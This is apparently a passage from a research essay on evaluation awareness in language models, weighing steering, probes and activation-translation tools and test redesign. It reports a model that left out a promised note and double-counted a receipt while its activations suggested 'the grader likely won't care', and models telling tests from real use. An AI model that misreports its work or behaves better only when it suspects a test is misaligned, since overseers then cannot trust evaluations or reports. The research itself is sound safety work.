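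An intervention that changes the behaviour by pushing the activations along a direction shows that the direction affects the behaviour, but whether the direction represents what its name says remains a hypothesis. Donnelly and colleagues raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8% by pushing along their direction, and cut it to 0.2% by pushing the other way. Yet on three of the four datasets, the same direction was no better than guessing at detecting the sign. Pushing by the same amount along random directions would at least show whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

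The sign is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had noted that it was answering a test question, but not where it had been suspicious of the user's intentions. The sign may therefore miss the kind of awareness that matters most for safety tests, and some of the tools' apparent failures could be errors in the label.

Using several measures at once works better, but only when they agree. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared audit conversations with real ones using probes and the model's own ratings of how realistic each conversation seemed. The probes could not distinguish real coding sessions from audits built from them, while the ratings partly could. The opposite was true for invented scenarios in a working coding environment. Anthropic warns that probes may encode spurious concepts, and that a model questioned afterwards may form a suspicion it didn't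 have during the conversation.

Tools that translate activations into sentences produce more vivid evidence but have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an expense audit in which two rules covered the same receipt. The model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool translated its activations as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and left out the note. The translation fits what the model did next, which is some evidence that it is accurate. But Anthropic searched for such mismatches in conversations that its monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so the example doesn't show how often this happens or how often the tool is wrong.

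Researchers can avoid much of the labelling problem by changing the test instead of the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, and that removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own situation eliminated the awareness. If a safety gain survives in versions of a test that models rarely recognise as a test, recognition is an unlikely explanation for the gain, however the network represents it. I think this reply largely succeeds if researchers can show that recognition fell.

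It is becoming difficult to build tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. The AI Security Institute used new methods to make its tests of Opus 5 more realistic, and the model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs in the main evaluation. But when the testers showed it a real transcript paired with a synthetic copy, it picked out the real one 95% of the time. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that the model's good results represented its behaviour in deployment.

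### Compensation and generality

Blocking a route may lead other parts of the network to compensate, as research on self-repair found with ablations. A model that has lost its main representation of "test" might rely on a weaker one and behave almost as before. This problem applies mainly to null results. If suppression makes a model misbehave more, compensation can only have made the increase smaller, although the intervention may have damaged the model in other ways. If suppression changes nothing, then before concluding that awareness didn't matter, the researcher has to show by a separate measure that it fell.

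The last objection is that an explanation may fit only one model. Donnelly and colleagues used one model and one training recipe, and they note earlier work in which the effect of awareness on safety differed between models in both size and direction. Awareness can make a model less safe, as it did when Mythos 5 mistook real systems for a simulation.

Testing one model is enough for a developer that only needs to explain the model it is about to release, if the tests use the final version. Someone who publishes a training recipe for others to use needs evidence from more than one model. In the August study, Chen and colleagues showed that their methods still improved scores on larger models. However, a recipe could raise scores by making a small model more honest but a larger one better at recognising tests. Anyone who claims that the mechanism carries over has to repeat the negative controls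 and the interventions on the larger model, as well as the benchmark.
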